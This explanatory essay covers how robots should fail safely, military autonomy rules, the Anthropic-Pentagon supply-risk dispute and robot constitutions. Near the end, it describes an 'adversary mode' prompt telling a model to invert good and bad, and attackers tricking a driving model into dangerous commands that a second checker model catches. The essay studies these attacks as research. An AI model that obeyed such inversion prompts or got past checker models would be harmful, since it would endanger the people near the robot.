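Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which Agility's latest model, Digit 5, drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The robot can also stand still or move out of the way, and Pras Velagapudi, Agility's technology chief, says the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". The video gives little indication of how often the robot will fail to notice someone. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that a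 manager will be able to stop the robot with a pendant, and that other systems will help it detect people beyond the reach of its own sensors. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

Sitting down also takes time. If it takes two seconds and a person is approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the robot has to start when they are 4.8 metres away to be seated before they come within falling distance. A circle of that radius covers 73 square metres. Daniel Diez, Agility's business chief, complained to Bloomberg about having to surround every robot with "10-by-20" plexiglass walls, which would enclose about 19 square metres if he meant feet. Without walls, the robot needs nearly four times as much clear floor, but only when someone is around. That is a good trade in a quiet warehouse, but in a busy aisle the robot might spend much of its shift seated.

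Prather and Keller give a simpler example of a keep-out zone, with a radius equal to the robot's height and a shape that depends on how the robot is moving. If someone enters it, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and stays practically motionless, posed so that if it fell, it would fall away from them. Prather and Keller offer this as an illustration, not a recommended requirement. They also mention air bags, and overhead gantries for hazardous areas.

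The study grades how a robot responds to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- **Level 0:** cut all power immediately.
- **Level 1:** apply the brakes.
- **Level 2:** curl up, whatever the surroundings.
- **Level 3:** look at the surroundings, then move to a safe state. Level 3-1 adds enough reserve power to do this after the main supply fails.
- **Level 4:** always operate so that a failure or loss of power would not endanger anyone nearby.

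For a fixed arm, level 1 is usually enough. For a humanoid, levels 2 and 3 both require part of the robot to keep working after the failure. Level 4 avoids this because the robot takes precautions beforehand, but it severely restricts what the robot can do. A robot standing between two people can't be ready to fall away from both of them, and one that hands someone a heavy box probably has to lean towards them.

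It is also hard to say how reliable any of this is. The performance levels for a factory robot's stops are based on dangerous failures per hour, but a humanoid can slip on a wet floor even when every part is working properly. Prather and Keller suggest borrowing from the car industry, where ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but can't cope with the situation.

### The planned standard for balancing robots

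ISO is developing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. According to ISO's proposal, existing standards leave a gap because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings.

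The new standard won't cover homes, hospitals or armed forces. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, and points to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots elsewhere. But Prather and Keller found that ISO 13482's guidance on stability is simply to minimise instability and consult the stability standards for wheelchairs. Humanoids outside those workplaces, which are the most likely to fall on a child, will therefore have the least specific rules about falling.

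Another exclusion covers robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, for example by remote control, even though these robots fall just as hard as other robots.

In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, still under review. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication in mid-2028. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) allowed up to four years. A second part, on integrating these robots into a workplace, will come separately. Digit 5 should ship before either part is ready. Until the standard is ready, the manufacturer of a balancing robot bears the whole burden of proving that it is safe enough.

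Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them, which makes sense while designs are changing so quickly. But Prather and Keller complain that existing requirements are already too loose. For example, mobile robots have to avoid instability, but the requirements give no figure for how much is acceptable. An outcome such as "the robot does not fall on people" needs a test and a pass mark, because otherwise any manufacturer could claim to have achieved it.

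iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reports the publication of the first international standard for evaluating how legged robots move, with tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The standard measures performance, so a robot could do well and still be dangerous when it falls. Prather and Keller also propose a test in which someone knocks the robot off balance and measures the impact and the robot's final pose. They would let the pass marks vary by setting. A robot that works among the public might need better balance but less precise hands than one in a factory.

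### Holding a patient, an instrument or a doorway

A robot that lifts patients out of bed must not drop them when its power fails. If it freezes instead, a patient can hang in the sling for a minute without much harm, but an hour could be dangerous, particularly for someone who has trouble breathing. The patient is safe once they are sitting or lying on something solid. Brakes that close when the power fails would hold the patient at first, and a hand-operated release would then let a nurse lower them slowly.

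IEC 63310 is the standard for robots that assist people in daily life. According to Prather and Keller, it calls for robots that help people move, except those that are worn or run on wheels, to be able to complete their intended task. When a patient is halfway between the bed and a chair, that is closer to the right approach than an order to stop.

A surgical robot may need several kinds of stop at once. If it is cutting with an electric current, the current should shut off immediately, as in category 0. The arms should hold still under power, as in category 2, because limp arms could let the instruments sag into the tissue. A clamp on a bleeding artery should stay shut.

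Holding still is only temporarily safe here too, since the patient keeps breathing and could move against a rigid instrument. The operation is in a safe state when the instruments are out of the body and any bleeding is under control. The robot usually can't reach that state alone, so it has to keep control of the instruments until a surgeon takes over. Keeping control is therefore part of the robot's essential performance.

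A delivery robot that stops in front of a fire exit could trap everyone in the corridor, even though it isn't touching anyone. An ordinary protective stop makes this worse, because the robot stays put when its sensors detect people crowding towards the exit. Its safe state is at rest outside the escape route. When the alarm sounds, it could move to the nearest free space, slowly and gently enough that bumping into someone would do no harm. If its battery is dead, people need to be able to release the brakes and push it aside.

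It would be better still if the robot never waited in front of an exit. The manufacturer can't know where the exits are, so this has to be a site rule. A humanoid may need a stricter rule, because a 66-kilogram robot lying across a doorway is hard to move.

### Can a person always make the robot safe?

A humanoid's safe state depends on its body, a surgical robot's on its task, and a delivery robot's on its location. "A person can always bring the robot to its safe state" is therefore a better fixed constraint than "always stop". Every robot would have a button for this, which would make an arm brake, a humanoid sit down, and a patient lift lower its patient.

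"Always" slightly overstates the rule, because pressing a stop button can't help a humanoid that is halfway through a fall. The rule can apply only while the robot can still reach its safe state.

The harder objection is that the person pressing the stop button may be wrong. Suppose a robot is dragging an unconscious man out of a smoke-filled building, and a bystander presses the button because he thinks it is attacking the man. If the robot stops or puts the man down, the man may die. If it treats "outside, in fresh air" as the safe state and keeps going, the bystander sees it ignore its stop button.

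The robot could have an exception for rescues, but it would have to recognise them very reliably. Suppose people press the button 10,000 times and only one press interrupts a real rescue. If the robot mistakes other situations for rescues just 1% of the time, it will ignore about 100 legitimate orders to stop for the sake of that one rescue. Some of those orders will come from people it is hurting. For a general-purpose robot, obeying the bystander is the better rule, even though someone will occasionally die as a result. Fewer people would die if someone who understands the situation could restart the robot quickly.

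The numbers are different for a fire brigade's robot, which might spend most of its working hours on rescues, so it makes sense for the crew to control the stop and for bystanders to have to ask the crew to use it. An army would have its own reasons for not letting strangers switch off its robots. So even this rule needs a site-specific rule about who may stop the robot.

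## Which rules survive in military use?

Many military robots are not weapons, and most ordinary safety rules still work for them. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Ukraine uses drones and ground robots to evacuate casualties, carry supplies, and lay and clear mines, as well as to attack.

### Robots without weapons

A robot that carries ammunition can crush the soldier loading it, and a bomb disposal robot's arm can trap a technician's hand in the workshop. Factory robots pose the same kinds of hazards, and factory safety rules mostly work for these military robots too.

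The civilian standards ISO 10218 and the draft of ISO 13482 both exclude military robots. The US armed forces have their own general method for assessing hazards, Military Standard 882E. Under it, engineers grade hazards much as an integrator does, but the more serious the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

The purposes of the rules carry over to military use better than the specific functions that serve them. A factory truck beeps when it reverses to warn people nearby. Near the front, a beep could get people killed, so the robot might instead buzz a handset that each soldier carries. This wouldn't warn villagers, who have no handsets, so the robot also has to detect people and stop for them.

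Military use also changes settings such as the speed limit. Suppose a robot has to carry a wounded soldier 2 km to a medic. The trip takes 24 minutes at a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, and under seven minutes at 5 metres per second. The robot is more likely to crash at the higher speed, but the wounded soldier, like a surgical patient, bears most of that risk and also gets the benefit. Soldiers standing beside the track get no benefit, so the robot should still slow down near them.

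The right response to a lost radio link depends on the job. CSIS notes that almost every unmanned system needs a continuous link to its operator, and that most become useless when the enemy jams it. A robot carrying a casualty shouldn't just stop in the open. It could go back the way it came without a link. A bomb disposal robot gripping a device should probably hold still, because an unplanned movement could set the device off.

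The protective stop is the hardest rule to keep. If a supply truck always stops for a person in the road, anyone can halt it for an ambush by standing there. An army will therefore want an operator to be able to override the stop. But most people in a road aren't attackers, so the truck should stop by default, and a human operator should have to decide on each override.

The law of war adds a site rule that factories don't have. It protects medical transports from attack, but only while an army uses them exclusively for medical work. A robot that carries ammunition forward and brings casualties back can't display a red cross on the way out, even though the machine, the software and the road are the same in both directions.

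### What replaces "do not harm people"

"Injure nobody" can't be the purpose of a rule for a weapon. The law of armed conflict has narrower duties instead, most clearly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Soldiers who have surrendered, or are too badly wounded to fight, are also off limits.
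- **Proportionality:** attackers may not go ahead if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precaution:** attackers must do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Distinction is the closest of these to a fixed constraint, because no commander may waive it. It is also very hard for a machine to follow. Suppose 10 fighters are hiding among 990 civilians in a market, and a program classifies 99% of each group correctly. It will label about 20 people as fighters, and half of them will be civilians. Carrying a rifle isn't a reliable sign of a fighter either, since farmers carry rifles in some places.

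An engineer can't program a robot beforehand with a fixed rule for proportionality. An attack that would probably kill two civilians might be lawful if it destroyed the headquarters directing an offensive, and unlawful if it destroyed one parked truck. The target's value depends on the rest of the battle, which the robot's cameras can't see. A commander can judge proportionality in advance for a small area and a short time, but that judgement becomes less reliable with every hour.

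The legal duty of precaution includes something like a protective stop. If a school bus pulls up beside the target, someone or something has to notice and break off the attack. The law requires only what is possible, so it doesn't require this of a missile that can't change course after launch. But an army that could feasibly have used a weapon with an abort function may have to explain why it didn't.

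These duties bind states and the people who plan and carry out attacks. A robot can't have these duties, so a "law-abiding weapon" means one that lets its users obey the law.

Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state to review each new weapon and determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. The legal review covers the weapon, while the commander is responsible for each attack. ISO 10218 divides responsibility in a similar way, with the maker responsible for the robot arm and the integrator for the cell. In both cases, an update to the AI model can make the earlier assessment out of date without visibly changing the machine.

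### The American directive, step by step

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. The directive does not cover unarmed robots.

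The directive's first requirement is that the design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot. A defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's process for approving weapons that choose their own targets.

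Testers must then show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After a change, they check that its critical safety features still work. Before the military puts an autonomous weapon into use, reviewers also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get an operator's input before continuing. The directive requires this function in every weapon, but the limits are settings that the commander chooses for each mission, in hours and kilometres.

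The rule on lost communications has changed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) said that if semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms lost their link, they were not to select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule, though it does require designers to guard against failures, including those caused by jamming. A drone designed to pick its own targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior approval rather than being ruled out. CSIS's account of jamming in Ukraine suggests why a military might want the change.

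Trained operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department's AI principles require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This ability is meant only for the operator, so a weapon need not stop when the people it is aimed at order it to.

The last step is senior review. An autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before it enters service. Each approval comes from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries, who check the earlier steps and confirm that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change enough to fall outside the approval. Similarly, an integrator has to review a robot arm again when its job changes from handling tissues to handling hot bolts.

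Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The most important are operator-supervised defensive systems that shoot at objects, such as incoming missiles, when there is too little time for a person to approve each shot. An autonomous weapon meant to select people as targets needs the review, but the directive doesn't ban it.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2023 version drops the 2012 rule that the waiver couldn't cover the legal review. The change probably matters less than it seems, because a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of these weapons.

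These rules are meant to avoid "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders didn't intend to target. The directive adds that reducing this risk doesn't mean "never engaging targets". Unlike an idle factory robot, which is useless but safe, a ship's missile defence that does nothing can get the crew killed.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive's strongest requirements are procedural, and the officials who approve a weapon work for the institution that wants it. But a factory that assesses its own robot cell has the same conflict of interest, and few factories need the six signatures that the directive requires.

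### Has the directive changed?

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version in 2025 or since, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. An update is now due. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered one within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. Friendly fire is a useful test of the directive because even someone who doesn't care about enemy civilians wants a weapon that can tell people apart.

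CSIS wants the update to cover more than drones and missiles. Software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them can make the lethal decision, even if each drone only carries out commands. CSIS would count that software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. This makes sense because the danger depends on how the parts work together, which is also why an integrator assesses a whole robot cell.

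### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that banned blinding lasers in 1995. They disagree about whether existing law is enough.

More than 100 states want a new law on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Most such proposals would ban some weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and all those that target people. It would limit where, for how long and against what targets the others could be used, and require human supervision.

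Supporters of a treaty argue that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person, and that when it kills the wrong one, there may be nobody to blame. The second argument appears in the title of Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. That is true of the machine, but the law can still hold the commander accountable. This is harder when the commander acted reasonably and the weapon did something no one foresaw, because a civilian may have been killed without anyone committing a crime.

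China has proposed a much narrower ban, covering only lethal weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that also meet other criteria. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict them.

Russia and the United States have resisted binding rules, and India and Israel have also opposed a new treaty in past talks. They mainly argue that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to every weapon, whatever its technology. The United States has also argued for years that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more precise, and the June memorandum repeats the point. This could well be true of some weapons. If so, a ban on all autonomous weapons would lead to more civilian deaths, but the Red Cross proposal would still allow precise weapons that attack tanks or missiles.

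Definitions are another obstacle. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and people routinely confuse different kinds. A state can easily support a ban on "killer robots" if the definition excludes its own weapons.

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was the treaty supporters' best chance so far. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, and an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. On 21 November, they settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including Russia and the United States. Stanciuc reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

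Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They wouldn't need Russia's consent, but the treaty wouldn't bind Russia.

The two sides agree more about what a weapon may do than the collapse suggests. The American directive already limits where and for how long a weapon may attack, as the Red Cross wants. The United States and the Red Cross disagree about whether such limits should bind every state and whether a machine may ever select people as targets.

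### The robot makers' pledge

Without a treaty, a company could try to rule out weapons for all its customers. In October 2022, the robot makers Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

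The companies worried in their letter that armed versions of widely available robots would harm people and damage public trust in the robots. This is a sensible commercial fear as well as an ethical one, since a family might not want a robot at home after seeing the same model carry a rifle on the news. The companies didn't object to the weapons that states already used for defence.

Buyers have armed such robots anyway. In 2023, US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree Go1. In 2024, the American company Throwflame began selling a $9,420 robot dog with a flamethrower on its back, also apparently built on a Unitree machine. The same year, the Chinese army showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. Observers thought it looked like a Unitree model, but Unitree said it didn't sell to the military.

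This doesn't prove that Unitree broke its promise, because the pledge covers what the makers do, and a buyer can attach a gun without their help. But it shows that the pledge isn't a fixed constraint, since it controls only some sales and depends on the customer after that. The pledge also doesn't bind competitors that didn't sign it, such as Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog had appeared with a rifle in 2021.

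A technical lock would be stronger, but it is hard to design. The robot can't tell a rifle from a camera of the same weight by the load on its legs. The maker could block all equipment it hasn't approved, but that would also stop a fire brigade from fitting its own gas sensor. Even then, a determined army could replace the software. The lock would mostly stop amateurs, which is still useful when the robot costs less than a used car and many of them can afford one.

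### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI suppliers have more control than robot makers, because they can put limits in the model, in the contract or in the service that runs it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to keep two contractual limits on the US military's use of its models. The question of which limits survive military use arises for any model offered to both factories and armies, although this dispute wasn't about a particular robot.

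Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the history from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and on 3 March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

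Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could enable mass surveillance on a scale existing law hadn't anticipated. The government, citing national security, rejected any restrictions, as Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It believed the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses a tool. It also worried that a supplier able to change its model could interfere with military operations.

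Each side has a point. Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters and courts for its wars. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons because the law on them is unsettled, as the Geneva talks show. A supplier is also well placed to know when its product isn't good enough for a job, which is much the same reason Google DeepMind bans its robot model from safety-critical uses.

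The government used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that these are challenged in different courts, so the company sued in both San Francisco and Washington, D.C. In August, the San Francisco court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. According to *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Mealey's), the court found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by designating it a risk because of its public comments about the safe use of Claude.

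On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the court based its account of the department's reasons largely on a memorandum by an under secretary.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't seem to have decided by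 early December.

Both rulings concern what the government may do to a company that refuses to sell AI for autonomous weapons. They don't settle whether the company may refuse. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. That would leave both sides free, but the supplier's rule would then hold only for customers who accept it.

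The June memorandum goes further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable as a rule against remote interference, because soldiers shouldn't discover during a battle that a company has changed their software.

This argument is weaker against limits that the supplier builds in and discloses before the sale. A Class I factory robot can't lift an engine, but nobody calls its maker a security risk, because buyers know the limit in advance and can choose a stronger robot.

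## How well do robot models follow written rules, general and specific?

A supplier can limit a robot through its hardware, as with a Class I arm, or through a contract. If the robot runs on a foundation model, the supplier can also put a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language, in the model's prompt. According to Sermanet and colleagues, roboticists said in 2009 that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English, which nobody knew how to program. Language models have removed this obstacle, so a ward manager could now add a rule about sterile packets in a minute, without retraining the model, although the robot might not follow it.

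### A constitution written by hand

Google DeepMind tried an early robot constitution in AutoRT, a system that let a fleet of robots choose their own tasks in order to collect training data. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, used 53 one-armed robots in four office buildings over seven months, and the robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks. At each stop, a vision-language model (VLM) described the scene and a language model proposed things to do with the objects in it. The constitution had three main groups of rules:

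- **Foundational rules** adapted Asimov's laws.
- **Safety rules** discouraged tasks that involved people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment.
- **Embodiment rules** described the robot's body, including the heaviest load it could carry and the fact that it had only one arm. It shouldn't try to hold a fridge open while taking out a drink, for example.

People could also add an instruction of their own, such as to collect gardening tasks.

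The embodiment rules don't fit neatly into either fixed constraints or site rules. They hold wherever this robot works but would be wrong for a two-armed robot running the same model, because that robot could manage the fridge. Someone has to rewrite them for each new body, even in the same building.

The team used the same code in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. They changed only the area where the robots could drive, so setting up in a new place took about a day. One constitution was enough for all these places partly because it ruled out so much. A robot that avoids everything sharp doesn't need separate rules for box cutters and kitchen knives, but it also can't bring anyone a knife.

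The language model applied the constitution when it proposed tasks and again when it filtered them. In ordinary scenes, 228 of the 259 proposed tasks (88%) were acceptable. Filtering raised the acceptable share to 93%, but the filter caught only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks and also rejected 28 acceptable ones. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed all went to human remote operators, who rejected them.

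Ahn and colleagues also set up five difficult scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. They compared three prompts for proposing tasks, with and without a filter that used the constitution:

| Prompt for proposing tasks | Safe tasks without a filter | Safe tasks after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately unsafe | 27% | 87% |
| Ordinary, with no rules | 18% | 57% |
| With the constitution | 70% | 83% |

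A second look at the tasks helped little without the written rules. The filter caught 34 of the 36 unsafe tasks from the deliberately unsafe prompt when it had the constitution, but only 4 without it.

Oddly, this prompt also led to the highest share of safe tasks after filtering, probably because blatant dangers are easy to spot. When the model had the rules from the start, the filter caught only 10 of its 15 unsafe proposals, presumably because they were subtler. The resulting list was still more useful, with 25 safe tasks instead of 13.

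Even so, one in six of the tasks on that list was unsafe. Ahn and colleagues accept that a model may not follow its prompt. They added conventional robot controls as another layer of safety and had each human supervisor watch three to five of the mobile robots.

### Writing rules from pictures

A constitution written by hand covers only the dangers its authors think of. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tried to overcome this limitation by generating rules from pictures.

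The researchers started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices, taken from the viewpoint of a robot or a person doing chores. A VLM suggested a way to make each scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a tabletop, and an image generator made the change. The VLM then described several situations in which a robot might encounter the scene, along with good and bad instructions for each and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

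Whether an action is acceptable depends heavily on the imagined situation. Picking up a chainsaw to cut through a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

This process produces thousands of overlapping rules. The simplest way to turn them into a constitution is to pick some at random. Sermanet and colleagues also tried merging, in which a program goes through the list and adds a rule only if it covers something new and creates no ethical conflict.

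A language model then improved some constitutions by amending them. It invented a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, rewrote the rule to handle that case, and repeated this until it found no more such cases or reached a set number of rounds. The change to Asimov's First Law that lets a robot perform surgery was made this way.

Amending a rule makes it longer but not necessarily more specific. Sermanet and colleagues found that after ten rounds of amendment, the rules tended to be wordy and quite general. The rules in their best-scoring constitution averaged over 2,300 characters, or most of a page. This makes their results harder to interpret, because a long constitution could be a list of precise rules or a few broad principles with many exceptions.

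### General rules depend on the model's judgement

The researchers built a set of test questions, called the ASIMOV benchmark, to compare constitutions. Each question describes a situation, often with an image, and gives an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen while the stove is on. People labelled 1,140 of the instructions as desirable or undesirable. A VLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then judged whether each instruction violated the constitution in its prompt. The score is how often the model's judgments matched people's labels, and guessing would get about 50%.

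The researchers tested 339 constitutions in two modes. In normal mode, the model simply answered. In adversary mode, they told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. They did this to see how much of the model's judgement came from the written rules.

| Constitution | Length (characters) | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
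| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last row has the best average of the two modes, although the much shorter "Good Person" constitution did slightly better in normal mode.

In normal mode, the choice of constitution hardly mattered. Even the three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. If all 1,140 labels counted equally, chance could move a score by about two percentage points either way, and the best of 339 constitutions probably owes some of its score to luck. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the high scores of very short constitutions may reflect the model more than the rules.

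In adversary mode, the differences were much larger. "Do no harm" depends on the model's judgement of what counts as harm, so anyone who corrupts that judgement also corrupts the rule. Sermanet and colleagues contrast this with "Do not exit the fenced area", a rule that might suit a factory. Applying it requires information about where the fence is and where the robot is going, but no judgement about what is good.

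The figures for the model without a constitution are not directly comparable with the others. It had no rules to check, so the researchers asked it whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a more ambiguous question. In adversary mode it also had no rules to help it resist. It would have scored about 16% if it had reversed every answer as instructed, so its score of 33.6% means that it only partly complied. Comparing constitutions with each other is fairer. Going from Asimov's laws to the longest constitution in the table added about 16 points in adversary mode and less than three in normal mode.

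Adversary mode is also a fairly gentle attack, because it reminds the robot to follow its constitution strictly, which a real attacker wouldn't do. The results are good evidence about which rules work without the model's good judgement, but weaker evidence about which would stop an attacker.

The methods for improving constitutions had mixed results. Averaged over both modes, 128 rules picked at random from those generated from images scored 77.9%, while 128 merged rules scored 74.5%. Ten rounds of amending raised the merged set's score to 84.3% but lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. One possible reason for the drop is that an exception such as "unless this minimises harm" calls for more judgement, which a corrupted model lacks.

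The best-scoring constitution would be hard to use in practice. Its 298,000 characters come to roughly 75,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), which is more than half of what Gemini Robotics ER 2 can take as input. It is also about as long as a short novel, so a ward manager is unlikely to check it for mistakes. The 32-rule constitution in the table is one twenty-fourth as long and scored only about two points lower in each mode, so it is a better choice for almost anyone.

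Precise rules can also have unintended effects. In a live video test, a model with a constitution correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and objected to cutting a hand. In another test, it forbade cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues don't consider the egg objection a mistake, because people disagree about the ethics of eating eggs. A vegan household might want such a rule.

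They also tried having a second model check commands before the robot received them. In seven driving situations, attackers had tricked the first model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. The second model caught all seven commands with some of the constitutions, but it also caught them all without a constitution when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and warned it about tricks. An independent check seems well worth having, but seven situations are too few to show how much the constitution adds to it.

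### Has anyone tested a site's own rules?

Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws, cultures and organisations differ. One of their generated rules forbids touching door handles without adult supervision. This rule would make a robot useless in most buildings, but a hospital that wants a person with the robot at all times might keep it. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that rules with very high agreement everywhere could serve as a shared base, and that people at each site should edit the rest.

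This is sensible advice, but their experiments don't test it. The "specific" constitutions were more detailed than the others, but none was written for a particular place, and the experiments tested them all on the same mixture of questions about homes, offices and other settings. A constitution written for a ward could score worse on this test because of rules that are correct for the ward. The rule about door handles, for example, would lead to wrong answers on questions about a robot in someone's house.

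No published experiment seems to compare a constitution written for one site with a general one at that site. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Staff on a hospital ward could label a few hundred instructions, and researchers could then give the same model the general constitution, the ward's rules, or both. They could also test the ward's rules in a family kitchen to see how much harm site-specific rules do at the wrong site.

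The ward's rules would probably work better against dangers that outsiders don't think of, such as wiping a sterile scalpel with a cloth, and the general rules against those that the staff forgot to write down. If so, the robot should have both, but the two sets could conflict, and somebody would have to decide which takes priority.

Some evidence suggests that rules carry over from one kind of situation to another. Part of the ASIMOV benchmark uses reports of real injuries from American emergency departments. On this part, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7% of the time without a constitution and 94.7% with six rules generated only from images of homes and offices. Asimov's laws lowered its score slightly, to 87.6%, but raised GPT-4 Turbo's. This part has just 163 human labels, so the differences amount to a handful of answers.

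### Rules about the robot's body

The fence rule needs no moral judgement, but it can still be hard to follow because a model has to see where the fence is. In 2025, models were surprisingly bad at applying precise rules to what they saw.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which includes 164 tasks that each combine an image with a limit on what the robot may do. In one, the robot can lift up to 10 kg with each arm, has to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and can't lift anything heavier. The model has to point to the objects in the image that are within its limits, and pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation.

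The researchers took inspiration from industrial standards, including ISO 10218. Some limits describe the robot's body, such as how wide its gripper opens. Others are closer to site rules, such as staying inside a defined area or, for sterility, not touching anything on the floor.

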